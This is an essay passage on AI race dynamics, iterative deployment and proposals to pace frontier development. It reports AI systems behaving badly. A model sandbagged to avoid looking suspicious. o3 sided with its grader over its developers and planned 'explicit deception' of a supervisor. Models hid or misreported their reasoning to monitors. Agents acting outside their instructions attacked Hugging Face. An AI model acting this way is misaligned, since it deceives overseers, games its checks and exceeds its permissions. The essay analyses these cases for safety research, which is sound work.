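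The best-known analysis of this choice is *Decoding Intentions* (2023) by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Toner was CSET's director of strategy and also sat on OpenAI's board. The paper is mainly about how governments and companies can make their intentions believable. Anyone can claim to care about safety, so *Decoding Intentions* focuses on costly signals, which are statements or actions that will lose the sender money, reputation or political support if it fails to follow through.

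They distinguish four ways of paying:

- A company ties its hands when it makes a public commitment that it would be embarrassed to break.
- It bears sunk costs when it pays at the outset, for example by building testing facilities.
- It takes on installment costs when it commits itself to paying in the future.
- It bears reducible costs when it pays at the outset but may earn the money back, for example by investing in models that are easier to interpret.

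Imbrie, Daniels and Toner treated Anthropic's delay as an installment cost because the company accepted that it might permanently lose future revenue. They wrote that waiting until another company had released a similarly capable product showed Anthropic was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT "appeared to spur."

They were harder on OpenAI. They considered the GPT-4 system card a real attempt to signal responsibility, since it frankly described the model's faults. But they thought the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier, without a comparable report, had overshadowed it. The launch had created a sense of urgency at other companies, which then tried to speed up or get around their own safety and ethics reviews. The paper described this as "strikingly similar" to the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. Altman reportedly objected to the paper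 and tried to have Toner removed from the board, shortly before the board dismissed him in November 2023. He returned within days, and Toner left the board.

*Decoding Intentions* is a study of signals and doesn't measure acceleration. Its evidence of corner-cutting consists largely of events that journalists had reported that winter, such as Google's green lane, so it adds more interpretation than new facts. The phrase "appeared to spur" fairly describes what anyone could know.

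Anthropic's restraint also shows how little one company can do alone to slow the race. It held back a capable chatbot for most of a year, but the race began anyway as soon as OpenAI, which had fewer hesitations, released ChatGPT. If Claude would have drawn as much attention as ChatGPT did, Anthropic may have delayed the race by some months. But Anthropic was little known, and Claude might have drawn far less.

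It is also unclear whether the delay reflected a lasting policy. Many outsiders believed that Anthropic had decided to stay near the frontier for its research but never to release the most capable model. People close to the company have since disagreed about whether it ever followed such a rule. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has acknowledged that leading the field also accelerates it.

### What forecasters told OpenAI about GPT-4

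Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI tried to estimate the risk that the launch would speed up the race. It recruited forecasters based on their numerical track records in forecasting competitions rather than their credentials in AI. It asked them how changing the launch's timing, its publicity or how OpenAI sold the model would affect concrete indicators of acceleration.

The forecasters predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, including OpenAI delaying GPT-4 by a further six months and publicising it more quietly than GPT-3.

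OpenAI said that acceleration risk was one of its reasons for spending six months on safety work before launching GPT-4. It released the model on 14 March 2023 without waiting the further six months. OpenAI didn't say in the system card why it had decided against a longer delay, or whether the forecasts had affected the launch.

OpenAI wrote that it had learned from recent deployments that a quiet communications strategy can have limited effect, "in particular when novel accessible capabilities are concerned." It gave no example, but ChatGPT fits the description, because OpenAI hardly advertised it and its users publicized it instead. So a developer can't count on modest publicity to keep a release from alarming its rivals. If the product is new and easy to use, the developer can limit the reaction only by releasing it later or to fewer people.

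OpenAI also studied how GPT-4 might affect international stability. It concluded that the model's most likely international effect would be to increase demand for competitors' products in other countries, which was already happening in China. It listed many factors that can speed up AI development, including government innovation policies, informal alliances between states and the know-how scientists share with one another.

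The forecast deserves some weight because it went against OpenAI's interests. The company was about to launch a product when it published a prediction that waiting would be safer in one important respect. But OpenAI called its method experimental, and it did not publish the number of forecasters, the indicators they used or the size of the effect they expected. The predicted reduction in acceleration could therefore mean slowing rivals by a week or by a year.

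Forecasters earn their track records on questions whose answers become known, but nobody will ever know what rivals would have done if OpenAI had launched GPT-4 in September instead of March. The exercise shows what skilled people expected, which is probably the most such an exercise could show.

### A rule that depends on what rivals do

Two years later, OpenAI made its competitors' behaviour a factor in its own safety rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI that could cause "severe harm," defined as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or doing hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. A model reaches High capability if it significantly increases an existing danger of this kind, for instance by helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical capability if it creates an unprecedented kind of danger. OpenAI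 requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one.

The April 2025 version added a section on "marginal risk," which covers cases where a rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the level of safeguards it requires in the same area. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must acknowledge the change publicly. To avoid "a race to the bottom on safety," it must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to back this up.

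*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of its new safety rules, says that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." In response, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up" (Goldman and Kahn, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025). Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took the line as a sign that nothing the company says about AI safety is "carved in stone" and that competitive pressure governs its decisions. Other experts praised the update's clearer risk categories and OpenAI's decision to publish it voluntarily.

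The rule is based on a sensible idea. If anyone can already get dangerous help from an unprotected model, strict safeguards on a second model prevent little additional harm while still hindering doctors and security researchers with legitimate questions. The rule also forbids OpenAI from letting its standards fall below its rival's, so it can lower them only after the rival does.

The test about overall risk gets easier to pass as rivals behave worse. When one dangerous system is already available without protection, almost any additional system will seem to add little risk. Several companies could reason this way, and each could be right that its own release added little, while standards across the industry fell to just above those of the least careful developer. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can act without the company's internal Safety Advisory Group, although the board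 can reverse the decision. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks from AI.

The rule shows that OpenAI expects competition to affect its standards, but not that competition has already lowered them. Other evidence is more direct. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The same week, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that developers were increasingly publishing the promised documentation well after launching their models, or not at all.

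The critics would expect this, but racing is not the only possible cause. OpenAI attributed its faster releases to advances in reasoning, which let it improve models with less new training, and it was building automated tests to keep up. A small update to a model the company has already tested may well take less time to review than an entirely new model. Shorter reviews would be stronger evidence of racing if reviews of the largest steps had also become shorter.

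### Would the race have started anyway?

Defenders of early release reply that rivals were already building, and they have a good deal of evidence. Google had comparable technology, and Anthropic had Claude. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so OpenAI can't have built it because of the excitement over ChatGPT. CNAS traced the Chinese government's strategic interest in AI back to at least 2017.

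This reply is much stronger against the claim that ChatGPT sped up capability than against the claim that it sped up deployment. If Google had the technology and had chosen not to release it, ChatGPT changed that choice. Bard appeared less than four months after ChatGPT, which is hardly long enough to develop such a system from nothing, so the first competing chatbots were probably mostly technology that companies already had and now felt they had to release. Testing whether ChatGPT also sped up capability would require looking at later models, which companies planned and paid for after ChatGPT had alarmed them.

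Another reply is that secrecy would not have lasted. OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3.5, so any customer could have built a chat interface for it. Several companies had similar systems, and one of them would eventually have released its own. Students made copies of GPT-2 within months, which also suggests that secrecy would have been brief.

Grace responded to such arguments by saying she suspected that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any pressure, however slight, as irresistible. They then assume that a technology with economic value is inevitable and that a delay is worthless if it can't last forever. History has many counterexamples. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although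 the disease was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have largely avoided human cloning, even without an explicit agreement.

These cases show that "sooner or later" can mean decades. But regulation or stigma held back several of the technologies on Grace's list, and chatbots in 2022 faced little of either. With so many companies close to launching a chatbot, another would probably have done so within a year or two, though even a year's delay would have been long for this industry.

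Some defenders go further and argue that a later release would have been worse. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back until GPT-4 was ready, the public's first capable chatbot would have been a stronger one, and governments would have started paying attention later. Grace lists a general version of this argument among the objections to slowing down, which is that faster work on AI may make progress smoother, and smoothness may matter more than extra time. The compute overhang argument is similar. The defenders' argument is reasonable about policymakers, who react to what they can see, but it is less convincing about the size of the shock, because ChatGPT was already a very large one and GPT-4 followed before most institutions had got used to it.

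Grace also reports Scott Alexander's objection that criticism of AI progress mostly discourages the friendliest and most careful companies, so the reckless ones develop advanced AI first. Anthropic's experience in 2022 fits this. By waiting, it gave up revenue and influence, and a faster rival decided when the public would get access to the technology. But companies can use this argument to justify almost anything, since each can regard itself as the careful one.

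The order of events is well established, and so is much of the reasoning inside Google and Meta, because employees described it at the time. This evidence makes a strong case that ChatGPT led other companies to release chatbots sooner, and a fair case that it led them to shorten their reviews. It cannot show how much sooner more powerful AI will arrive as a result, because nobody can observe what would have happened if ChatGPT had not been released.

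Suppose OpenAI had held ChatGPT back for three and a half months and launched it together with GPT-4. If investors respond to how impressive the best public system is, they would have invested about as much by the summer of 2023 as they actually did, and the delay would have changed little. If instead it takes a fixed time after a release causes alarm to raise money, order chips and build data centres, everything that depended on the new money would have come up to three and a half months later. The actual effect would probably have been somewhere in between. The leading companies were already well funded in 2022 and may have been working at close to full speed, which would make the effect smaller. If AI speeds up AI research, though, early gains could grow.

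The answer also depends on what OpenAI would have done instead. A short delay might have made little difference, but selling only to businesses for several years could have made a large one. People who disagree about whether ChatGPT started the race or hardly mattered often have different delays in mind.

The first release of a new kind of product probably causes most of whatever speed-up public releases produce. Once Google had declared a code red over ChatGPT, one more chatbot gave it little new reason to hurry. The objection therefore applies more to the launch of ChatGPT than to any single update since, although a company that releases new models every few months also regularly gives its rivals a new model to beat.

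## The case that small steps cannot teach what matters most

Even if public releases hurried nobody, iterative deployment could still fail if the worst faults don't appear in weak systems, or appear in a form that misleads people. Trial and error works in most engineering, but it requires that people notice failures, that they can try again afterward, and that the failures resemble what the next version will do. Critics who fear superintelligence expect its most dangerous faults to violate at least one of these conditions.

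### When trial and error works

In spring 2025, users noticed ChatGPT's exaggerated flattery within days. Some cheating is just as easy to see. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked a version of OpenAI's o3 model for an odd number while a stray note mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model gave an even number. Other faults can't be detected from the result alone. The same paper cites a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks."

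Most chatbot failures are survivable. If a hosted model gives bad medical advice, some people may be hurt, but the developer can correct the model. If a model with open weights helps someone make a pandemic virus, the developer can't recall the copies, and the lesson comes too late to prevent the outbreak. If an AI took power from people, nobody would be in a position to apply the lesson.

What a developer learns from one model also has to apply to the next. If users get past a model's refusals by phrasing a dangerous request as a poem, its successor will probably have the same weakness, because the company trained both in much the same way. But if a model leaves its monitoring software alone only because it can't disable the software, the developer learns little about what a successor that could disable it would do.

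### Wentworth's argument

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth starts from the fact that trial and error has succeeded in other fields. He argues that where people can see AI's problems and work on them, they will probably fix them, and humanity will probably survive. So if AI does kill everyone, it will most likely be because this process failed. He concludes that people who want to reduce the risk should focus on the ways it could fail.

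This argument doesn't show that a breakdown is likely. It also assumes that companies fix the faults they can see, which is doubtful if they are racing. And a researcher may achieve more on a problem that allows experiments than on a deadlier one that doesn't, or may find a way to make experiments possible on the deadlier one.

Two ways that learning from small steps can fail were already well known: a sudden jump in capability, and an AI that behaves well in order to deceive people. Wentworth considers some simpler failures more robust. He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. They stop reporting errors, the software fails silently, and customers are no better off. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback works the same way. In this method, people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers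 more common. This fixes some problems but also favours whatever faults the raters overlook, even if the model is neither clever nor cunning.

One direct challenge to iterative deployment is that a developer that learns of a fault from its users, and trains the model until they stop complaining, may have removed only the part of the fault that users could see.

People may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks a future model to design a cheap fusion generator that anyone could build in a garage. The design works, and the plans spread around the world, but nobody has thought to ask whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb. Public use would not reveal the danger until somebody tried to make one.

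An AI could warn people about such things, but they would have to know whether to believe it. Wentworth describes a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder out of dung, coal and brimstone. One AI tells him that the powder will explode, and another tells him that the ceremony lets the enemy see from afar. The lord lacks the background to tell which is right. He could test the claim only by mixing explosives at home, following an AI's instructions that he doesn't understand.

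Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but harmed the public in ways that took decades of large-scale use to show. It is his most persuasive example because it actually happened. But lead was already a known poison, so people failed to act on a warning as well as to see the harm. They eventually removed the lead, and could do so because the harm was slow and left society functioning.

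His last example comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. We can use trial and error to find out what persuades Bob to vote for Alice, because the result is easy to measure, but not to find out whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Similarly, a company can count how many users come back to its chatbot but will struggle to learn from that whether they are better off.

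### The first system that could take over

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, argue that developers can practise only on AIs too weak to defeat humanity, but their methods have to work on AIs that could. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls these two periods "before" and "after." In the first, developers can still study their systems, retrain them and switch them off. The second begins with the first AI that would defeat humanity if it tried. In an earlier essay, Yudkowsky described the task as getting alignment right on the "first critical try."

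The argument has four premises. Some AI will eventually be able to overpower everyone who might stop it. It may then behave differently from its predecessors, because actions that would have failed for them would now succeed. Nobody understands the inner workings of these models well enough to predict the difference. People would not get another chance if they misjudged it. If all of this is true, years of good behaviour by weaker systems are poor evidence of how the first strong one will behave. Similarly, a bank may know that a clerk is honest with a cash drawer that the manager counts every night, but know little about how the clerk would behave alone in an open vault.

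Smaller steps don't close this gap. Even if capability rises smoothly, as OpenAI expects, the outcome of a takeover attempt can still change from failure to success at some point. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem with space probes, which engineers test on the ground but can't reach for repairs after launch.

The premise about overpowering everyone can be disputed. If several companies advance in small steps, the first AI that could have defeated an unprepared world will face others almost as strong, which people could use for defence. That helps only if the defending AIs are trustworthy, but companies that train their models in similar ways may give them similar faults.

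Even if the first critical try has to succeed, earlier tries may still teach something. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon at the first attempt, two months after Apollo 10 rehearsed the descent to about 15 kilometres above the surface. But an AI system, unlike the Moon, might behave differently during a rehearsal.

### Is there a better way to practise?

Defenders of iteration expect serious faults to appear in mild forms first. A model that learns to deceive is unlikely to be good at it right away, so its early attempts should be easy enough to catch. Current models provide some evidence for this. In a transcript from Højmark and colleagues, a version of o3 planned to promise a supervisor that it would never use a file-editing tool and then use it anyway. Its written reasoning described this as "explicit deception."

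Wentworth worries that if the developer then trains the model until such transcripts stop appearing, the training may remove only the evidence of deception and leave the deception in place. So mild failures help most when the developer looks for the cause, then checks the fix with a test that the training could not have taught the model to pass.

Developers may be able to see faults that users can't, and their methods of finding them may improve as models do. Researchers can now detect some of a model's unspoken reasoning from its internal activity. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8 this way and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the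 model's behaviour changed and its training scores fell.

Stronger models could help with this search, but people will face the medieval lord's difficulty again if they can't check the models' findings. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, but nobody has an equivalent check for the claim that a model means well.

Defenders also say that no alternative offers any practice. This is a good argument against a one-time launch, which would still be a first critical try, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky and Soares, who want governments to stop anyone from making the attempt. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a response to Wentworth, considers whether developers could start from an AI that is more or less under control and work carefully towards one that fully accepts correction. It still says that trying to build a superintelligence of this kind would be reckless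 and probably fail.

Practice doesn't require release, either. A developer can experiment on a model that no customer has ever used.

### What changed during one training run

The study of o3 by Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is an experiment of this kind. It also gives unusually direct evidence on whether a lesson about an earlier model holds for a later one.

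The researchers were interested in reward-seeking. In reinforcement learning, a grader, often automatic, scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn reward-seeking, which means doing whatever it expects the grader to reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the model behaves the same way in both cases.

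To tell them apart, the researchers planted false beliefs. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained two copies of the same model on them. One copy learned that the grader prefers a certain style of code and that users prefer the opposite. The other learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted and never how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. If R is the share of answers that use style *f*, the measure is:

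R(grader prefers *f*, users prefer the opposite) − R(grader prefers the opposite, users prefer *f*)

The score is zero for a model that ignores both parties, positive for one that sides with the grader, and negative for one that sides with users.

The researchers applied this to four versions of o3, saved at different points in a single capabilities training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions favored the grader more, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python problems but smaller and less certain on more realistic programming exercises.

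Next they replaced code style with honesty as the point of conflict between the grader and OpenAI's leadership. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, taught that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, taught that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

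Someone who had tested only the early version would have concluded that the model's honesty depended little on what it thought the grader wanted. That conclusion was badly wrong for the same model after more training. The 9% figure is more revealing than the 87%, because the late version was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before anyone planted a belief. Once it had learned that honesty would score well, it mostly kept its word. A test in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator showed the same pattern.

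The method also passed a check on two models that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained to cheat. On one style of code, one cheating model shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for its original version. The other shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for its original.

The evidence on o3 comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and from versions without the safety training that a product would get. The researchers had to adjust their method many times before it worked reliably, so a failure to find reward-seeking in another model could mean either that there is none or that the set-up was poor. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study during a training course and did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after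 reinforcement learning. That result is hard to interpret for the same reason. Højmark and colleagues also warn that more capable models might notice the planted beliefs and hide their preferences.

### Why traits spread that nobody rewarded

OpenAI did not intend to reward o3 for pleasing its grader at the expense of its developers. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for why traits become more or less common during reinforcement learning. It aims to measure each training pressure so that developers can address the cause of a bad trait instead of arguing about it in general terms.

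*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) approaches a similar problem with an equation that George Price devised for evolution in 1970. In its simplest form, the change in how common a trait is equals the covariance between the trait and success, divided by average success:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Suppose that the model thinks about the grader in 20 of 100 attempts at a task, and that these attempts score 0.7 on average while the others score 0.5. The average score is 0.54, and the covariance between thinking about the grader and the score is 0.032. If training makes attempts more common in proportion to their scores, the share in which the model thinks about the grader rises from 20% to about 26% in one round. This trait was not part of the grading and spread only because it was correlated with high scores.

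Van der Weij and colleagues' framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, used a toy model to reach a similar hypothesis. A trick that suits only one kind of task gets less practice as the developer adds other kinds, while working out what the grader wants can be rewarded on all of them. In the toy model, reward-seeking could start very rare and still dominate by the end if the training was varied enough.

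This is awkward for iterative deployment, because developers often respond to a fault by adding similar cases to the training. Each addition might fix its own fault, but as the cases become more varied, training might also reward the model more for pleasing graders in general. Nobody has yet shown that such repairs have this effect on released products.

There is some evidence against this view. OpenAI (2026) found that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that target beneficial traits improved results on dozens of tests, including some in areas the training didn't cover, and that the gains held up under adversarial pressure. This is encouraging about how models will behave in new situations, but it doesn't establish that the gains would survive in a later generation of models. A reward-seeking model might also do well on such tests, since they are graded just as training is.

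The studies collected in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* suggest that bad traits don't always carry over from one model to another. In 2025, Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat on its real coding tasks also became misaligned more broadly, to the point of sabotage. When Britain's AI Security Institute repeated the work on open models, the models consistently learned to cheat but did not become broadly misaligned as consistently.

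### Which lessons carry over

In 2025, OpenAI called lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive". How useful they are depends a good deal on what they are about.

Lessons about people probably stay useful longest. Fraudsters will want much the same things from the next model, and users will keep trusting confident answers too much. A company that has learned to spot a bad update and reverse it within hours can also use that skill on any hosted model, as long as the model can't interfere.

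Methods for finding faults apply to new models better than the findings do. A developer could repeat the o3 experiment on each new model, but it would be unwise to assume the old result still holds. The methods also become less effective over time. In one transcript, when researchers simply put the grader's and users' preferences in the prompt, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and wrote the code that users preferred.

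Warnings from one model carry over to other models better than reassurance does. Once one training run has produced a model whose honesty depends on its grader, every developer has a reason to check for the same problem, even if their own models turn out not to have it. A year of good behaviour from one model gives much less assurance about a successor that is better at recognising tests, or that could succeed at things its predecessor never had a chance to try.

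Developers can learn a lot about users and misuse from a public release, but much less about why a model behaves well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary of the o3 study for OpenAI's research blog, advises developers to look for reward-seeking during training, not only after deployment.

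## The case for slower or gated development

A model can do harm before any customer uses it, and during 2026 this changed the argument about iterative deployment. A growing number of people, including the heads of two leading companies, came to think that controlling the pace of releases is not enough. Companies now use their strongest models internally before anyone else can use them, partly to build the next models. A company could therefore release nothing for a year and still move as fast as ever towards systems it can't control, or release a modest update every month while the gap between its internal and public models kept growing.

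Advocates of slower or gated development want to control development itself, whereas iterative deployment mostly concerns release. Pacing means limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. Gating means requiring a company to meet a condition before it continues, such as waiting a fixed time or showing that its safeguards work. A gate can apply before training, before internal use or before release.

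### What happens to a model before release

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) predicted that developers would first use the most advanced AI systems internally and would never release some of them. It gave an economic reason. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a model that can do part of their job may be worth more to the company than to any customer. The first company to have such a model can use it to build a better one and extend its lead. Selling access brings in revenue, but it also shows rivals what the company has.

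They worried most that a company might unknowingly hand its research to a scheming model, one that covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, or might gain so much capability out of public view that it could threaten democratic institutions. They recommended testing for scheming before internal use, limiting which employees can use the most capable systems, and writing a system card for selected staff and government agencies before internal deployment begins.

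The internal version of a model can also be more dangerous than the public one. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that customers get a model trained to refuse harmful requests, with filters and monitoring, while employees often use a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request. The internal version may also be able to read the company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Months of trouble-free public use are therefore weak evidence that the internal version is safe.

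Outsiders have few ways to learn about a model that a company uses only internally. When a company releases a model, users complain, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors look for weaknesses. Internal use brings none of this scrutiny, so regulators rely mostly on what the company tells them. Kwon and Casper contrast AI with nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with medicine, where companies must submit trial plans before testing a drug.

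Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts and found that most could be read as covering internal use. Kwon and Casper looked more closely at four of them in January 2026 and found large gaps.

| Law | How it treats internal use | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Appears to cover systems a company puts into service for its own use, except those built solely for scientific research | The company decides which changes are big enough to need a new assessment |
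| California's SB 53 | Requires quarterly summaries of internal use and incident reports within 15 days | Key terms such as "extensively" have no definition, and nobody independent checks the summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | Requires similar summaries, registration of developers and incident reports within 72 hours | The same undefined terms, no independent checks and no protection for whistleblowers |
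| Proposed US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Lets regulators request code, data and weights | Regulators can enforce it only when a company releases a system |

The laws also assume that a system stays much the same between assessments. Public models change at identifiable moments because customers want stable versions. But a company can retrain or reconnect an internal system at any time, so a quarterly summary may describe a version that no longer exists.

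In 2025 this argument rested largely on incentives. Stix and colleagues acknowledged that no public evidence showed whether companies examined their internal systems less carefully than their products.

### The gap between internal and public models

On 24 November 2026, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released, and had struggled to make them safe enough for the public. Mills also reported that the models were difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading account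 of it for the people monitoring them.

Some employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. The companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would end iterative deployment at the frontier, although customers might still get products built with those models.

Spokespeople for OpenAI and Anthropic did not dispute that the gap exists. OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training and includes its own use of models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

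The report relies on anonymous sources and has the usual weaknesses. It doesn't measure the gap, "many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of it, and employees who talk to journalists about safety may be more worried than their colleagues. But public evidence supports its central claim. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

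In a leaked letter, the investment firm Situational Awareness estimated that Anthropic itself accounted for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than a tenth in the first half of 2026. It also estimated that more than 70% of Anthropic's compute went to training, experiments and its own use of Claude. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Patel cites these estimates. If the estimates are even roughly right, Anthropic uses less than half of its compute to serve customers.

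Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between internal and public models to grow, partly because the same release delay creates a larger gap when progress is faster. Suppose the public gets each model three months after the company does. If capability, on some scale, doubles every year, the public model is about 84% as capable as the internal one. If it doubles every three months, the public model is only half as capable.

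He also expects the delay to lengthen. To release a model, a company has to build filters, design an interface, arrange secure hosting with its cloud partners and satisfy its lawyers. It also has to train the model in things its researchers don't need, such as making slides. This work takes effort away from building the next model. Releases could also become unpopular once each new one visibly threatens another group of workers, and a company might then prefer to avoid the attention. Revenue from current models also matters less to a company that expects to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first. Iterative deployment requires releases to keep up with what developers have built, and with a longer delay even regular releases would not.

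### Amodei's case for pacing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly supported a slowdown in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for the change. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. He feared that this recursive self-improvement could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

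The other reason was an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents, acting outside their instructions, attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face and other targets. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with the same faults might be able to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He noted that milder incidents had occurred at other companies, including his own, and wanted every frontier developer to act as if its own agents had carried out this attack.

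Amodei doesn't want to halt training. He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
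2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

He favours a slowdown now, though he thinks one made little sense in 2023. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment risks to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

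Amodei partly agrees with the critics who say that weak systems can't teach what strong ones will require. Supporters of the compute overhang argument wanted to reach systems worth studying early, and he thinks developers have now reached them and should go more slowly. But his account of 2023 is debatable, since the safety researchers Scott Alexander spoke to that year already had plenty to study.

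*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the November sequel, turns the plan into an outline for US legislation and proposes five principles. It still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits of AI are so large. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the rest of the industry. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, quotes much of the essay's detail.

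- *Risk assessment.* Companies assess a new frontier model when they begin training it and again when they begin using it internally. They publicly disclose serious incidents.
- *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models.
- *Embedded evaluators.* The law extends Anthropic's voluntary step to every frontier company.
- *A speed limit.* A company has to wait before using a much more capable model to build even better ones.
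- *Pacing the frontier.* Capability may not run ahead of safety. Lifland describes the method as blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei also wants the government to be able to block internal training and use, as well as commercial releases, when the risk to the public is unacceptable. Unlike ordinary product regulation, this would let officials stop a model that its developer never meant to sell.

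The speed limit is the most novel of the five. Companies have used AI for years to make their chips run calculations more efficiently or to write code that filters data, and Amodei doesn't object to that. He fears "full" recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, which builds another, with no human involved or able to follow. He says AI can't yet do this but may be able to soon. To draw a line between the two, he proposes that a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. In the meantime, the company could still test the model, and its researchers could keep working with older ones.

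The rule would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company that improves its model a little every week might never have to wait, because no version would be significantly better than the last. If every small improvement started a new wait, researchers would always be working with a model at least two months old. Lawmakers would have to measure capability against a fixed earlier model, or accept that companies that take the smallest steps escape the limit.

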